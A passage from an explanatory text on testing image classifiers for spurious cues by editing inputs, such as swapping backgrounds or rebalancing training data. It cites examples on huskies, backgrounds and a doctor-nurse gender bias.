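In the husky photograph, someone could replace the snow with grass without changing the animal. If the prediction changes to "husky", the background caused the mistake. Replacing the snow with a white floor would then show whether the snow itself mattered or only its brightness, which can't be determined from a heatmap. Adding snow behind other huskies would show whether it can cause new mistakes. A badly edited photograph may change the prediction for unrelated reasons, so it helps to try several realistic replacements and check whether they give the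 same result.

If we suspect the classifier missed evidence, we learn little by removing the neglected part, because we already expect the score not to change. Making the part clearer is more useful, for example by photographing the syringe again with its barrel in full view. If the syringe score still doesn't rise, the classifier probably doesn't treat such barrels as evidence. If it does rise, the barrel may have been too small or too blurred in the original photo.

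A developer can also test a cue by itself. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, then gave it the backgrounds alone. It classified 97 per cent of them as the animal they usually appeared with. This shows, without an attribution method, that the network had learned to use backgrounds.

To find out how often the fault causes mistakes in practice, which none of these edits shows, a developer can compare error rates on many images with and without the cue, as with the purses, or change the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the training data for a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. The network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses, and their maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers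 added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network.

Accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent, and in the examples shown, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. This supports the diagnosis, but it is unclear whether both figures come from the same test images, and more varied photographs might have improved accuracy for other reasons. Editing only the hairstyle in the misclassified photographs would have tested more directly whether the network relied on it.
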